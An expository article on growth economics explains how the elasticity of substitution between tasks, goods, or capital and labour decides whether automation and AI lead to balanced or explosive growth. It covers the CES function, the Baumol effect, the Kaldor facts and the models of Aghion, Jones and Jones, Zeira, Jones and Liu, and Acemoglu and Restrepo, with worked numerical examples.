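# How the elasticity of substitution decides between explosive and balanced growth in models of automation

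## What the elasticity of substitution is and how it enters a growth model

Growth models of automation are small systems of equations that describe how output, wages and profits change as machines take over people's work. Economists have recently applied them to artificial intelligence, with very different results. In some models, output keeps growing at a steady few per cent a year even though machines end up doing almost everything, while in others the growth rate rises without limit. Trammell and Korinek (2020) survey the field in *Economic growth under transformative AI* and find models for most of the outcomes in between, as well as some in which growth slows down.

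Much of the disagreement is over one parameter, the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ. It measures how easily plentiful supplies of one thing make up for scarce supplies of another. Suppose a firm or a household buys two goods, and the price of the first falls by one per cent relative to the price of the second. The buyer shifts towards the first good, and σ is the percentage by which the quantity of the first rises relative to the quantity of the second. The response is strong when σ is 2 and weak when it is 0.5.

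The definition also works in reverse, from quantities to prices. If the supply of the first thing grows by one per cent relative to the second, its relative price must fall by 1/σ per cent for all of it to sell. Spending on it, relative to spending on the other, therefore changes by 1 − 1/σ per cent. When σ is below one, the price falls by more than the quantity rises, so the more plentiful thing takes a smaller share of spending. Economists call such a pair gross complements. The pair are gross substitutes when σ is above one, and the share of the more plentiful thing then rises. Trammell and Korinek illustrate the first case with food, which took far more of people's incomes when it was scarce, and the second with factory goods, which took a growing share of spending from handmade ones after the Industrial Revolution made factory goods abundant.

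The expression 1 − 1/σ, or (σ − 1)/σ, is called the substitution parameter, ρ. It is negative when σ is below one, zero when σ is one, and positive when σ is above one, with an upper limit of one. Many papers on automation give only ρ, from which σ can be calculated. For example, ρ = −1 means σ = 0.5, and ρ = 0.5 means σ = 2.

John Hicks introduced the elasticity in 1932, in a book on wages. De La Grandville and Solow (2016) observe in *Capital-labour substitution and economic growth* that economists have since used it mainly to explain how income divides between workers and the owners of capital. They quote the rule just derived, applied to inputs: the faster-growing input gains income share if σ is above one and loses it if σ is below one.

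### The CES function

Nothing in the definition forces σ to stay the same as quantities change. Modellers usually assume that it does, because the assumption gives them a single manageable formula, the CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"). Biddle (2020), in *The Origins of the CES Production Function*, traces its entry into economics to a 1961 paper by Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow. For two inputs X₁ and X₂ the function is

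Y = [a X₁^ρ + (1 − a) X₂^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where Y is output and a is a weight between zero and one. Doubling both inputs doubles output. If each input earns its marginal product, meaning the output that one more unit of it adds, then spending on X₁ relative to spending on X₂ equals a/(1 − a) times (X₁/X₂)^ρ. The table sets out what happens at different values of σ when X₁ grows for ever and X₂ stays where it is.

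| σ | ρ | Form of the function | Output as X₁ grows | Share of spending on X₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | −∞ | the smaller of the two, in a set ratio | stops rising when X₂ runs short | drops to zero |
| between 0 and 1 | negative | CES | approaches a ceiling set by X₂ | falls towards zero |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0 | X₁^a X₂^(1−a) | rises without limit, but less than in proportion | stays at a |
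| above 1 | between 0 and 1 | CES | rises without limit, in the end almost in proportion | rises towards one |
| infinite (perfect substitution) | 1 | a X₁ + (1 − a) X₂ | rises without limit, in the end almost in proportion | rises towards one |

Left and right shoes are the usual example of fixed proportions, because an extra left shoe is worth nothing by itself. Under perfect substitution, buyers choose whichever good is better value, and buy both only if the prices leave them indifferent. The Cobb-Douglas function, where σ = 1, lies on the border between two regions. At σ = 1 or below, output is zero if either input is missing, while above σ = 1 either input can produce output alone. When σ is below 1, output also has a ceiling if one input is held fixed. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, for example, output cannot exceed twice X₂, however large X₁ is.

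### Three elasticities under one symbol

An elasticity of substitution is always defined for a particular pair or set of things, and papers on automation use the same symbol for at least three such elasticities.

Some economists mean the elasticity of substitution between tasks in production. A task here is a unit of work needed for output. Labour does it until it is automated, and after that capital can do it. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, combine tasks in a CES function with σ below one and use "weak links" to mean tasks that are essential to output and limit it when they improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, use the same phrase as shorthand for σ < 1. Computing illustrates this idea. Charles Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that people today have 100 million times more transistors on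 their desks than people had in the 1970s but are plainly not 100 million times more productive.

Others mean the elasticity between goods in consumption, which depends on households' preferences rather than on technology. The mathematics is the same, and Trammell and Korinek compare the consumer to a factory that turns goods into satisfaction. But the elasticity is well defined only if people who grow richer at unchanged prices buy more of everything in the same proportions, and real households don't. They may spend a larger share of their budget on restaurants and health care as they grow richer, which a CES function leaves out.

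Another elasticity is the one between capital (machines, buildings, software) and labour in the economy as a whole. Growiec and Muck use σ for this elasticity and say that whether it is above or below one is crucial for long-run growth. The revised version of the survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) puts it at no more than one today.

The three need not agree. Take a task model in which capital does one fixed list of tasks and labour does the rest. There the elasticity between capital and labour equals the elasticity between tasks, because substituting capital for labour just means having more of some tasks and less of others. Now let machines do every task. Capital becomes a perfect substitute for labour, however badly the tasks substitute for one another. An estimate of one elasticity is therefore evidence about another only by way of a model that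 connects them, and two authors who disagree about "σ" may be talking about different things. (Readers of the wider growth literature will meet yet another σ, for the willingness of households to shift consumption between dates. It plays no part here.)

### The Baumol effect

William Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) explains why slow sectors can determine how fast a whole economy grows. It divides the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of labour grows at a constant rate r, and a stagnant sector, where it does not grow at all. Teaching was one of Baumol's examples of slow productivity growth, and live music was a more extreme one. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would not welcome attempts to reduce that. Since workers can move between sectors, wages rise together in both. Productivity growth offsets the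 higher wages in the progressive sector but not in the stagnant one, so the cost of the stagnant sector's product rises without limit relative to that of the progressive sector's.

The consequences depend on demand. If buyers keep the same division of spending between the two products, the stagnant sector's output shrinks towards zero relative to the other's. Baumol thought this was happening to fine hand-made furniture and might happen to the theatre. If people keep buying the two products in the same ratio, as he thought they more or less do with education, labour has to move into the stagnant sector until almost everyone works there. The growth rate of total output then falls towards zero, following r/(1 + Ke^(rt)), where t is time and K is a constant that depends on the ratio.

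In that formula, the fraction 1/(1 + Ke^(rt)) is the progressive sector's share of the labour force. Because wages are the only cost in Baumol's model, it is also that sector's share of spending. Total growth is the average of the two sectors' productivity growth rates, weighted by spending, and the weights shift steadily towards the sector whose productivity is not growing. In CES terms, the elasticity of substitution between goods is one in one of Baumol's two cases and zero in the other.

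In a numerical example, two consumer goods each start with half of spending. The quantity of the first grows at 10 per cent a year and that of the second at 1 per cent, compounding continuously. After 50 years, the quantity of the first relative to the second has grown about 90-fold, whatever σ is. The price at which households are willing to buy all of the first good depends on σ.

With σ = 0.5 between the goods, the fast good's relative price has to fall to about 1/8,100 of its old level. At that price, spending on ninety times the quantity is one ninetieth of spending on the slow good, or 1.1 per cent of the budget. Overall growth, the weighted average of the two goods' growth rates, falls to 1.1 per cent a year. With σ = 1, the relative price falls ninetyfold, each good keeps its half of spending, and growth stays at 5.5 per cent. With σ = 2, the relative price only has to fall to about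 a tenth of its old level, the fast good takes 90 per cent of spending, and growth rises to 9.1 per cent.

| Years elapsed | Growth at σ = 0.5 | Growth at σ = 1 | Growth at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| 25 | 1.9% | 5.5% | 7.8% |
| 50 | 1.1% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |

In the σ = 0.5 column, the fast good keeps growing at 10 per cent throughout and becomes almost free, so more of it adds little to total consumption. After 50 years, total consumption measured by the CES function is 3.3 times its starting level, against 15.6 times at σ = 1 and 45 times at σ = 2. At that point, an infinite supply of the fast good would raise the σ = 0.5 total by only about one per cent. Slowly improving goods hold back the growth of the total by taking up a rising share of spending, which is called the Baumol effect.

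The example takes the growth of the quantities as given, so the ratio of spending shares changes with the ratio of quantities raised to (σ − 1)/σ. Baumol took the growth of productivity as given and let labour move between sectors, so the ratio of shares changes with the ratio of productivities raised to σ − 1. The dividing line is σ = 1 in both cases, but the shares change at different speeds, so a reader comparing two papers has to check which growth rates each paper takes as given.

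The slowdown may depend on weighting growth by current spending, but national statisticians do much the same when they compute real GDP with chained indices, which update the price weights continually. *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* (Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi, 2019) reports that a model with several sectors, measured this way, naturally produces a gradual slowdown in GDP per worker like the one in the data.

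### Capital, saving and the Kaldor facts

A growth model has to explain growth rates that the two-good example simply assumed. Part of the explanation is capital. In most models of automation people save a constant fraction s of output and turn it into new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing stock wears out each year:

change in K = sY − δK

Trammell and Korinek defend the constant saving rate as very roughly true of developed countries over the past century or so. The equation shows the difference between capital and labour that makes σ so important here, which is that output can be used to make more machines but, in these models, not more people.

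Suppose the workforce and technology are fixed and savers keep adding machines. If σ between capital and labour is below one, the shortage of labour eventually stops growth. If σ equals one and there is no depreciation, output can rise without limit, but its growth rate falls towards zero. If σ is above one, accumulating capital can sustain growth by itself, provided that saving continues to exceed depreciation. In the extreme case, production needs no labour at all. This is the AK model, named after its production function Y = AK, where A is the yearly output of a unit of capital. The economy then grows at the rate sA − δ, where s is the share of output saved and δ is the depreciation rate. If s is 0.2 and A is 0.5, growth is 10 per cent a year before depreciation.

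Economies have grown for two centuries while still depending on labour, and the standard explanation is technology that makes each worker more productive. Production is then F(K, AL), where A now stands for the productivity of labour and grows at a constant rate g. If the population is constant and saving is sufficient for capital to keep up, K, Y and effective labour AL all end up growing at g. This is called balanced growth, in which the growth rate and the shares of income going to capital and labour are constant.

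Its appeal is that it reproduces a set of regularities listed by the economist Nicholas Kaldor. As Jones and Romer (2010) summarise them in *The New Kaldor Facts*, output per worker and capital per worker grow at sustained rates, while the return on capital, the ratio of capital to output and the income shares of capital and labour are stable. A sixth fact, that fast-growing countries differ in their growth rates, is usually omitted. Some papers date the Kaldor facts to 1957 and others to 1961. Smith (2019) quotes a 1957 statement about "remarkable historical constancies" and describes the 1961 list as the most often cited.

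Herrendorf and colleagues checked the facts against American and British data since the Second World War. In the United States, capital has been about 2.9 times yearly GDP and has earned a gross return of about 11 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a capital share of 32 per cent, which leaves 68 per cent for labour. They judge that constant trends still describe most of the data reasonably well, but growth in GDP per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and labour's share has fallen in the United States since 1990.

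These facts don't determine σ. On a balanced path, capital and effective labour grow at the same rate, so their ratio and the income shares stay constant at any value of σ. Even a model with σ above one can produce balanced growth in the past, as long as saving is too low for capital to grow faster than effective labour. The facts do constrain how past automation can be modelled. Aghion and colleagues make this point against an influential early model by Joseph Zeira, in which every advance in automation raises both the growth rate and the capital share. Automation has been under way since the Industrial Revolution, yet for most of the twentieth century neither the growth rate nor the capital share showed much of a trend in the United States.

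### Research, ideas and two kinds of explosion

The balanced path above takes the growth of technology for granted. Later models derive it from research, by means of an idea production function. In the common form that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995, research effort R and the existing level of technology A together produce new technology:

change in A = θ R^λ A^φ

The constant θ only sets the scale. The exponent λ describes how the flow of discoveries depends on the number of people doing research at once. If λ is below one, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the flow, for instance because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A positive φ means that earlier knowledge makes new discoveries easier, while a negative φ means that they get harder because the easy ones have already been made.

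Dividing by A gives the growth rate of technology, θ R^λ A^(φ−1), and here φ = 1 is another border. With a fixed number of researchers and φ below one, growth fades as A rises. At exactly one it is constant, and above one it accelerates. If φ is below one and the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology settles into steady growth at λn/(1 − φ), the rate at which growing research effort just makes up for the growing difficulty of discovery. Trammell and Korinek infer that φ has in fact been below one, since the number of researchers has risen enormously and productivity growth has not. They cite an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues of φ = −2.1. Taking λ as one, a research workforce that grew by 4 per cent a year would then sustain technological growth of about 1.3 per cent. (In the revised survey Trammell and Korinek write β for 1 − φ, a letter that Aghion and colleagues use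 for the share of tasks automated.)

Many people can use the same idea at once, which isn't true of a machine, and this difference matters a great deal for explosive growth. Jones and Romer give the example of the triangle with sides of three, four and five, which every carpenter can use at the same time to lay out a right angle. Twice the workers with twice the tools can therefore produce twice the output using the same ideas, and better ideas raise output further. If capital could also do the research, more output would pay for more machines, which would produce more ideas and raise output again, without being limited by the size of the human population. Whether this loop leads to explosive growth depends partly on σ again, this time between the tasks that make up research.

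Aghion and colleagues distinguish two possible forms of runaway growth. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. This happens in the AK economy if technology keeps improving its machines. When the output of a unit of capital doubles from a half to one, the 10 per cent growth from accumulation becomes 20 per cent, and the next doubling makes it 40. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This happens with an idea production function with φ = 2 and a fixed number of researchers, because the growth rate of technology is then proportional to its level. If technology initially grows at 2 per cent a year, its first doubling takes 25 years, the second twelve and a half, the third a little over six, and all the infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

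Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules out both infinite output and endless exponential growth. They treat both types of explosion as descriptions of a path an economy might follow for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short. The labels refer to the shape of the path, not its speed. A growth rate that rises from 2 to 2.1 per cent over a century is the start of a Type I explosion if nothing ever stops the rise. A permanent jump to 20 per cent is not an explosion, though it would change the world far more within a lifetime.

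## The case for bounded growth: an elasticity below one

Aghion and colleagues make the clearest argument that automation can continue forever without making growth explode. They treat AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation, so their model also has to fit the steady growth of the past. Their central assumption is that σ, which in this section means the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one.

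### From tasks to a production function

Output in the model comes from a very large number of tasks, numbered along a line from 0 to 1. (Aghion and colleagues also call them goods, and switch between the two words.) The tasks combine in a CES function in which each has the same weight:

Y = A [∫ X_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ), with ρ < 0

Here X_i is the amount done of task i, and the integral adds up the contributions of all the tasks. A is the general level of technology, which raises the output of everything. One unit of labour does one unit of any task. Once a task is automated, one unit of capital can also do one unit of it.

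Let b be the share of tasks automated. Since all tasks count equally, the economy does best to spread its capital K evenly over the automated tasks and its labour L evenly over the others. Each automated task then gets K/b units of capital, and each of the others gets L/(1 − b) units of labour. Putting these amounts into the CES function gives

Y = A [b (K/b)^ρ + (1 − b) (L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Because 1 − ρ equals 1/σ, collecting the terms in b turns this into

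Y = A [b^(1/σ) K^ρ + (1 − b)^(1/σ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

This is the ordinary CES function of capital and labour, except that the weights change as automation proceeds. If capital and labour each earn their marginal product, their incomes are in the ratio

capital income / labour income = (b/(1 − b))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^ρ

Automation raises the first factor and so raises capital's share of income. But accumulating capital raises K/L, which lowers capital's share because ρ is negative. This decline is the Baumol effect, with the automated tasks as the fast-growing goods.

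Suppose that σ is 0.5, machines do half the tasks (b = 0.5), and there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour. The ratio of capital income to labour income is then 0.1, and capital earns 9 per cent of income. If machines take over half of the remaining tasks, b rises to 0.75, the ratio rises ninefold, and capital earns 47 per cent. If the capital stock then doubles, capital's share falls to 31 per cent. If the stock grows ninefold instead, the share returns to 9 per cent. Aghion and colleagues call this a race between automation and accumulation. With σ = 2 there is no race, because both raise capital's share. The same round of automation raises it from 76 to 85 per cent, and doubling the capital stock then raises it to 89 per cent.

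### Better labour and thinner capital

One might expect automation to act like an improvement in machines. With σ below one it acts like an improvement in workers. To see this, write the production function as Y = A × F(BK, CL), where F is a CES function without weights and

B = b^(−1/(1 − σ)), C = (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ))

As b rises, C rises and B falls. With σ = 0.5, raising b from 0.5 to 0.75 increases C from 4 to 16, which has the same effect as making every worker four times as productive. It also reduces B from 4 to about 1.8, which has the same effect as losing more than half of the capital.

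When σ is below one, BK (times A) is the most the economy could produce with unlimited labour. Automation spreads the same capital over more tasks, so this maximum falls. CL (times A) is the most the economy could produce with unlimited capital, and it rises because automation leaves the same workforce fewer tasks to cover. On balance, output rises if there is more capital per automated task than labour per remaining task, that is, if K/b exceeds L/(1 − b). Otherwise, firms would have no reason to use the machines.

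When the elasticity is above one, neither input is essential, so the same formulas have a different interpretation. BK is what capital could produce without labour, and it rises as machines become able to do more tasks. CL is what labour could produce on the remaining tasks without capital, and it falls as those tasks become fewer. Automation therefore has the same effect as making capital more productive and labour less productive. For example, with σ = 2, raising b from 0.5 to 0.75 raises B from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts C from 0.5 to 0.25.

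The case for bounded growth rests on the limit that labour sets on output. However much capital there is, output cannot exceed A × L × (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)). With σ = 0.5 and people doing a tenth of the tasks, that maximum is 100 times what the same workforce would produce without any automation. With people doing one task in a hundred, it is 10,000 times. Because the maximum is finite, output can keep growing for ever only if the share of tasks left to people keeps shrinking or A keeps rising.

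### Automating a constant fraction of what remains

Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that balanced growth requires all technical progress to act like an increase in labour, unless the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour is exactly one. On a balanced path, capital grows as fast as output. If each unit of capital kept becoming more productive, effective capital would grow faster than output, and the shares of income going to capital and labour would change.

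Automation with σ below one comes close to meeting this requirement, because it improves labour. It also thins capital, but this effect is temporary, since B falls towards one as b approaches one. To make C grow at a constant rate, Aghion and colleagues therefore assume that each year machines take over a constant fraction θ of the tasks that people still do. (This θ, the automation rate, is unrelated to the constant in the idea production function.) The share of tasks left to people then falls at rate θ but never reaches zero. If A and the workforce stay constant, C grows at θ/(1 − σ), and in the long run so do output, capital and wages.

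Output grows faster than θ because tasks can partly replace one another. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, the labour in each remaining task grows at rate θ. If tasks had to be combined in fixed proportions (σ = 0), output could grow no faster than θ. When σ is above zero, production can use relatively less of the tasks that people do, so output can grow faster than the amount of each of those tasks.

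The equations also give capital's long-run share of income, which is (s/(g + δ))^ρ when A is one. Here g is the growth rate and s/(g + δ) is the ratio of capital to yearly output. The table gives the results for an automation rate of 1 per cent a year, a saving rate of 21 per cent and depreciation of 5 per cent. Aghion and colleagues do not report these results, which are calculated from their equations.

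| σ between tasks | Long-run growth | Capital relative to yearly output | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 3.3 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 2.0% | 3.0 | 33% |
| 0.75 | 4.0% | 2.3 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 10.0% | 1.4 | 96% |

The row for σ = 0.5 looks much like the postwar United States, with about 2 per cent growth and a capital share of about a third. It also agrees with the simulation that Aghion and colleagues report. They start with no automation, let C grow at 2 per cent a year and follow the economy for 500 years. Capital's share rises gradually from zero to about a third. By the time people do only 1 per cent of tasks, those tasks account for about two-thirds of all spending.

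The resemblance is not evidence that σ is 0.5, because a different θ would give 2 per cent growth at another elasticity, and the capital shares in the table assume that A, which sets how much a unit of capital can do, is one. With A = 2, the capital share at σ = 0.75 would be 60 per cent instead of 75. The growth rates don't depend on A, as long as A is constant and growth stays below the limit described next.

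The economy also approaches its long-run state slowly. With σ = 0.5, capital earns about 13 per cent of income after a century, when machines do 63 per cent of the tasks, and about 25 per cent after two centuries, when they do 86 per cent. The constant income shares that Kaldor described would therefore appear only late in the economy's history.

Growth can equal θ/(1 − σ) only up to a limit, which Aghion and colleagues mention in a footnote and credit to the economist Pascual Restrepo. Once machines do nearly everything and A is one, output cannot exceed the capital stock, so capital cannot grow faster than s − δ, or 16 per cent a year in the example. If θ/(1 − σ) is higher than this, effective labour outgrows capital, capital becomes the scarce input, and its share of income rises to 100 per cent. The economy becomes an AK model that grows at 16 per cent. With θ at 1 per cent, this happens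 when σ is above about 0.94. With σ at 0.5, it happens when the automation rate θ is above 8 per cent.

Workers may do well even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. With σ = 0.5 and an automation rate of 10 per cent, long-run output grows at 16 per cent a year and wages grow at 12 per cent.

Growth is bounded in all these cases because its rate settles down, but it can still be fast. At σ = 0.9, output doubles every seven years. An economist who expects growth to stay near 2 per cent with AI must assume a low automation rate as well as an elasticity below one.

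### What happens when machines also improve

In the example so far, automation is the only kind of progress. Machines take over new tasks but never get better at old ones. Aghion and colleagues call this too extreme, and point to the plough, the tractor, the combine harvester and GPS tracking as successive improvements to a task that was already partly mechanical.

Suppose that A also grows at 2 per cent a year, while σ is 0.5 and the automation rate is still 1 per cent. The equations then give long-run growth of 4 per cent, with 2 percentage points from automation and 2 from A. Growth remains steady and bounded, but it is no longer balanced, because improving machines make the automated tasks ever cheaper and capital's share of income drifts towards zero.

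Faster automation could keep capital's share from falling. For the share to stay constant, b/(1 − b) must grow at exactly 1 − σ times the growth rate of capital per worker, which Aghion and colleagues call "very much a knife-edge condition". They simulate an economy that meets this condition for 150 years, with A growing at 2 per cent throughout, and then stop automation altogether. During the 150 years, the growth rate of output rises at an increasing pace.

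Growth accelerates because, with constant shares and a constant workforce, the growth rate of output equals the growth rate of A plus b times the growth rate of capital. Capital grows roughly in line with output, so with a higher b each improvement in A raises output more, because the extra output pays for extra machines. If capital and output grew at exactly the same rate, growth would be 2.5 per cent with a fifth of the tasks automated and 4 per cent with half. When automation stops, growth gradually falls back towards 2 per cent and capital's share declines.

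In the simulation, the capital share stays stable for a century and a half while automation proceeds, so a stable share does not show that little is changing in the economy. The simulation ends automation in year 150. If automation continued on the same schedule forever, the equations imply that the growth rate would rise without limit, which is a Type I explosion, even though σ is below one, people always have some tasks left, and labour keeps its share of income. An elasticity below one therefore rules out explosive growth only if there is also some limit on how fast automation proceeds.

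Aghion and colleagues try another path, which they think is closer to the American data. Automation alternates between thirty years in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks and thirty years in which they take over none, while A grows at 0.4 per cent a year throughout. Growth and the capital share then move in waves. Around year 100 the economy has a high capital share and slow growth, much like the United States in the years before they wrote. But they add that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, and that the capital share could as easily rise as fall after year 100. Reproducing the American combination is a weak test of the model, because it can produce so many other paths.

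### Better machines as a counterweight to automation

Aghion and colleagues suggest that growth can also be balanced if technology improves only capital, at exactly the rate at which automation thins capital out by spreading it across more tasks. The two effects cancel, leaving only the improvement in labour that automation brings. Aghion and colleagues thought this seemed unlikely in practice but left it for later work, which one of them, Benjamin Jones, took up with Xiaojie Liu.

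Jones and Liu (2022), in *A Framework for Economic Growth with Capital-Embodied Technical Change*, note that most of the great inventions since the Industrial Revolution, such as engines, electrical equipment and computers, are improvements in capital. Yet under Uzawa's theorem, balanced growth requires technical progress to act like an improvement in labour. Economists have usually avoided this conflict by setting σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, to one, where the two kinds of progress are equivalent. Jones and Liu, however, read most of the evidence as favouring an elasticity below one.

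Their model has the same CES combination of tasks and two kinds of invention. One lets capital take over a task from labour, which raises b. The other makes capital more productive in a task it already does. An index Z measures the average productivity of the machines in use. (It is a harmonic average, in which the least productive machines count most.) Capital's share of income then takes a very simple form:

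capital share = b/Z

When a computer takes over a new task, b rises and so does capital's share. When computers get faster, Z rises and capital's share falls, because σ is below one and the tasks they perform become cheap. If b and Z grow at the same rate, the share stays constant. Income per person then still grows at θ/(1 − σ), so faster computers keep automation from raising capital's share but don't add to long-run growth.

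Jones and Liu's most telling application is to computing, where the speed of calculation has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War. If the Baumol effect were the only force at work, spending on computing would have shrunk as a share of GDP, as spending on farm products did. Yet investment in computing equipment remains high in rich countries. Jones and Liu attribute this to the growing range of tasks that computers do, which offsets the falling cost of each task.

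This route to balance has an odd feature, which Jones and Liu call "limited innovation, limitless growth". Because b cannot exceed one and Z has to keep pace with b, Z also approaches a limit. Average machine quality stops improving in the long run, but income per person grows forever because people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and work with ever more capital. Jones and Liu suggest such a limit may be realistic if good inventions run out or physical laws cap efficiency.

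Individual machines can still keep improving without end. The average levels off because machines start out worse at tasks that are harder to automate, so firms adopt them later. In Jones and Liu's example, the initial productivity of a newly automated task has to fall in proportion to 1 − b, the share of tasks left to people. Firms adopt these less productive machines anyway because wages have risen by then. Inventors plausibly automate the easy tasks first, but the exact proportion is another special assumption. Later in the paper, firms choose how much to invest in each kind of invention, and a balanced path emerges there too.

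Balanced growth ends as soon as the two kinds of invention stop advancing in proportion. In the worst case for workers, each newly automated task gets a machine only just cheap enough to replace labour, and existing machines never improve. Wages then stay constant, while income per person grows at the automation rate and labour's share falls at the same rate. With θ at 1 per cent and σ at 0.5, total growth is 1 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

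Jones and Liu use US data on labour productivity and labour's share from 1947 to 2019 to infer b and Z for each year. Automation and machine quality advanced at broadly similar rates from the late 1940s to the early 1990s. Between 2000 and 2010 automation surged while average machine quality fell, and after 2010 both advanced together again, but more slowly. This is a helpful description of the data but not a test of the model, because two unobserved series chosen freely each year can match two observed ones even if the model is wrong.

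### New tasks

In the models so far, the list of tasks is fixed and machines take over more and more of it. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo drop that assumption in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), where researchers can either automate existing tasks or invent new ones in which people have the advantage over machines. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the share of tasks automated stays constant. Aghion and colleagues observe that this can keep both the growth rate and the capital share stable.

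This kind of balance doesn't require an elasticity below one. Even Zeira's model, where σ is exactly one, would fit the Kaldor facts if new tasks kept the share of tasks that are automated constant.

The pace of automation also depends on incentives here, which makes the balance less of a coincidence. Automation reduces the cost of producing with labour. That makes further automation less profitable and new tasks for people more profitable, so research shifts towards new tasks. If automation outpaces the creation of new tasks for a while, this shift moves the economy back towards its balanced path. The goods model of Aghion and colleagues has no comparable force, because the modeller sets the path of b.

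But in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the balanced path disappears if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long run, because the economy then automates every task. In a brief of the same year and title, they also accept that new tasks need not keep pace with automation, and that the profit motive may be too weak to ensure that they do. Their argument also depends on people being better than machines at new tasks, which has been true of most new work so far. If a machine could learn a new task as quickly as a person, people would lose that advantage, and inventing tasks would give labour no lasting relief.

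### How much depends on the path of automation

When σ is below one, labour limits output to a maximum of A × L × (1 − b)^(−1/(1 − σ)), so output cannot grow faster than this maximum in the long run. If A grows at a steady rate and the share of tasks left to people, 1 − b, shrinks no faster than at a constant rate, growth cannot explode, whatever happens to saving or the capital share. This is the robust part of the case, because it holds whether automation slows down, comes in waves or stops. If A is constant, however, growth fades to zero as automation slows towards zero.

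The argument fails if the remaining tasks disappear at an accelerating rate, which can happen even if automation looks steady. Suppose machines take over 1 per cent of the original tasks each year, instead of 1 per cent of those that remain. After thirty years, they do 30 per cent of the tasks on the first path and 26 per cent on the second. With σ = 0.5, effective labour is then growing at just under 3 per cent a year on the first path and 2 per cent on the second, a difference that other influences on growth could easily hide. After ninety years, the rates are 20 per cent and 2 per cent. Ten years later, people have no tasks left on the first path, and labour no longer limits growth. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically.

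The case for bounded growth therefore depends heavily on the constant-fraction assumption. It requires automation to get harder in just the right proportion, so that machines always need the same time to take over half of the remaining tasks, however few are left. The goods model doesn't explain why this should be so. Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that automation could outpace accumulation or fall behind it, depending on how one models the research that drives automation, and that economists don't know enough to choose among the possible assumptions.

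Some recent papers try to derive the path. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines become better at a task by accumulating data about it. The outcome depends on whether σ is below 1/η, where η measures how quickly the returns to data diminish. If it is, the economy puts more capital into the tasks for which it has little data, because those tasks limit total output. Machines catch up there, data grow in a balanced way across tasks, and automation spreads towards all of them. With an illustrative η of 0.2, the threshold is σ = 5, so the result covers all complements and some substitutes. Automation expands fast enough to outweigh the Baumol effect, and capital's share of income rises. Because investment flows to the bottleneck tasks, the model implies the opposite of the assumption that the last tasks always take longest to automate.

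Automation in research can weaken the limit in a similar way. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a paper on AI and invention, cites a growth model with a network of innovations. In that model, a singularity is possible despite bottlenecks if tasks are automated fast enough.

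## The borderline: an elasticity of exactly one

When the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is exactly one, the ratio of capital income to labour income is b/(1 − b), where b is the share of tasks automated. This ratio does not depend on the amount of capital per worker. Automation still raises capital's share of income, but accumulating capital no longer lowers it.

### Zeira's model

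The best-known model of this kind, from Zeira's *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), was originally meant to explain why some countries are so much richer than others. In the model, inventions save labour but require more capital. Only highly productive countries adopt them, because high wages make the machines worth using, and this widens the gap between those countries and the rest. In Zeira's later model, in *Machines as Engines of Growth*, machines also raise wages, so once an economy is productive enough to start industrialising, higher wages encourage it to use more machines.

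Aghion and colleagues reduce the 1998 model to a few lines. Output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of tasks:

Y = A X₁^a₁ X₂^a₂ X₃^a₃ …

The exponents a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on add up to one. Labour and capital do the tasks on the same terms as in the previous section. The economy does best to divide its capital among the automated tasks in proportion to their exponents, and its labour among the others in the same way. Apart from a constant, this gives

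Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

where α is the sum of the exponents of the automated tasks. If all tasks count equally, α is simply b. Automating another task moves its exponent from labour to capital, so α rises.

A higher α increases the effect of technology on output because people save part of any extra output and turn it into capital. If A improves by 1 per cent, output rises by 1 per cent at once. The capital stock eventually rises by 1 per cent too, which adds α per cent to output and leads to still more capital. In total, output rises by 1 + α + α² + … per cent, which equals 1/(1 − α) per cent. If A grows at rate g and the workforce is constant, long-run growth is therefore g/(1 − α). With g at 1 per cent, that is 1.5 per cent a year when α is one third, 2 per cent when it is one half, and 20 per cent when it is 0.95.

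The same multiplier applies to differences between countries, the amplification that interested Zeira. In this version, a country with twice the technology of another ends up with 2.8 times its income per worker when α is one third in both countries, and four times when α is one half.

Growth can take more than a century to approach its long-run rate. Suppose that α jumps from one third to 0.95, that 5 per cent of capital wears out each year, and that the jump does not immediately change the ratio of output to capital. Growth is 2.4 per cent just after the jump and about 9 per cent a century later, which is still less than half of its long-run rate.

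Zeira's model fits the twentieth century badly. If automation had raised α from one third to one half, then with g at 1 per cent, growth would have risen from 1.5 to 2 per cent and labour's share of income would have fallen from 67 to 50 per cent. A slowdown in other kinds of progress that cut g to 0.75 per cent could have offset the rise in growth, but not the fall in labour's share, which depends on α alone. The model can match stable shares only if α stays constant, as it would if new tasks kept pace with automation.

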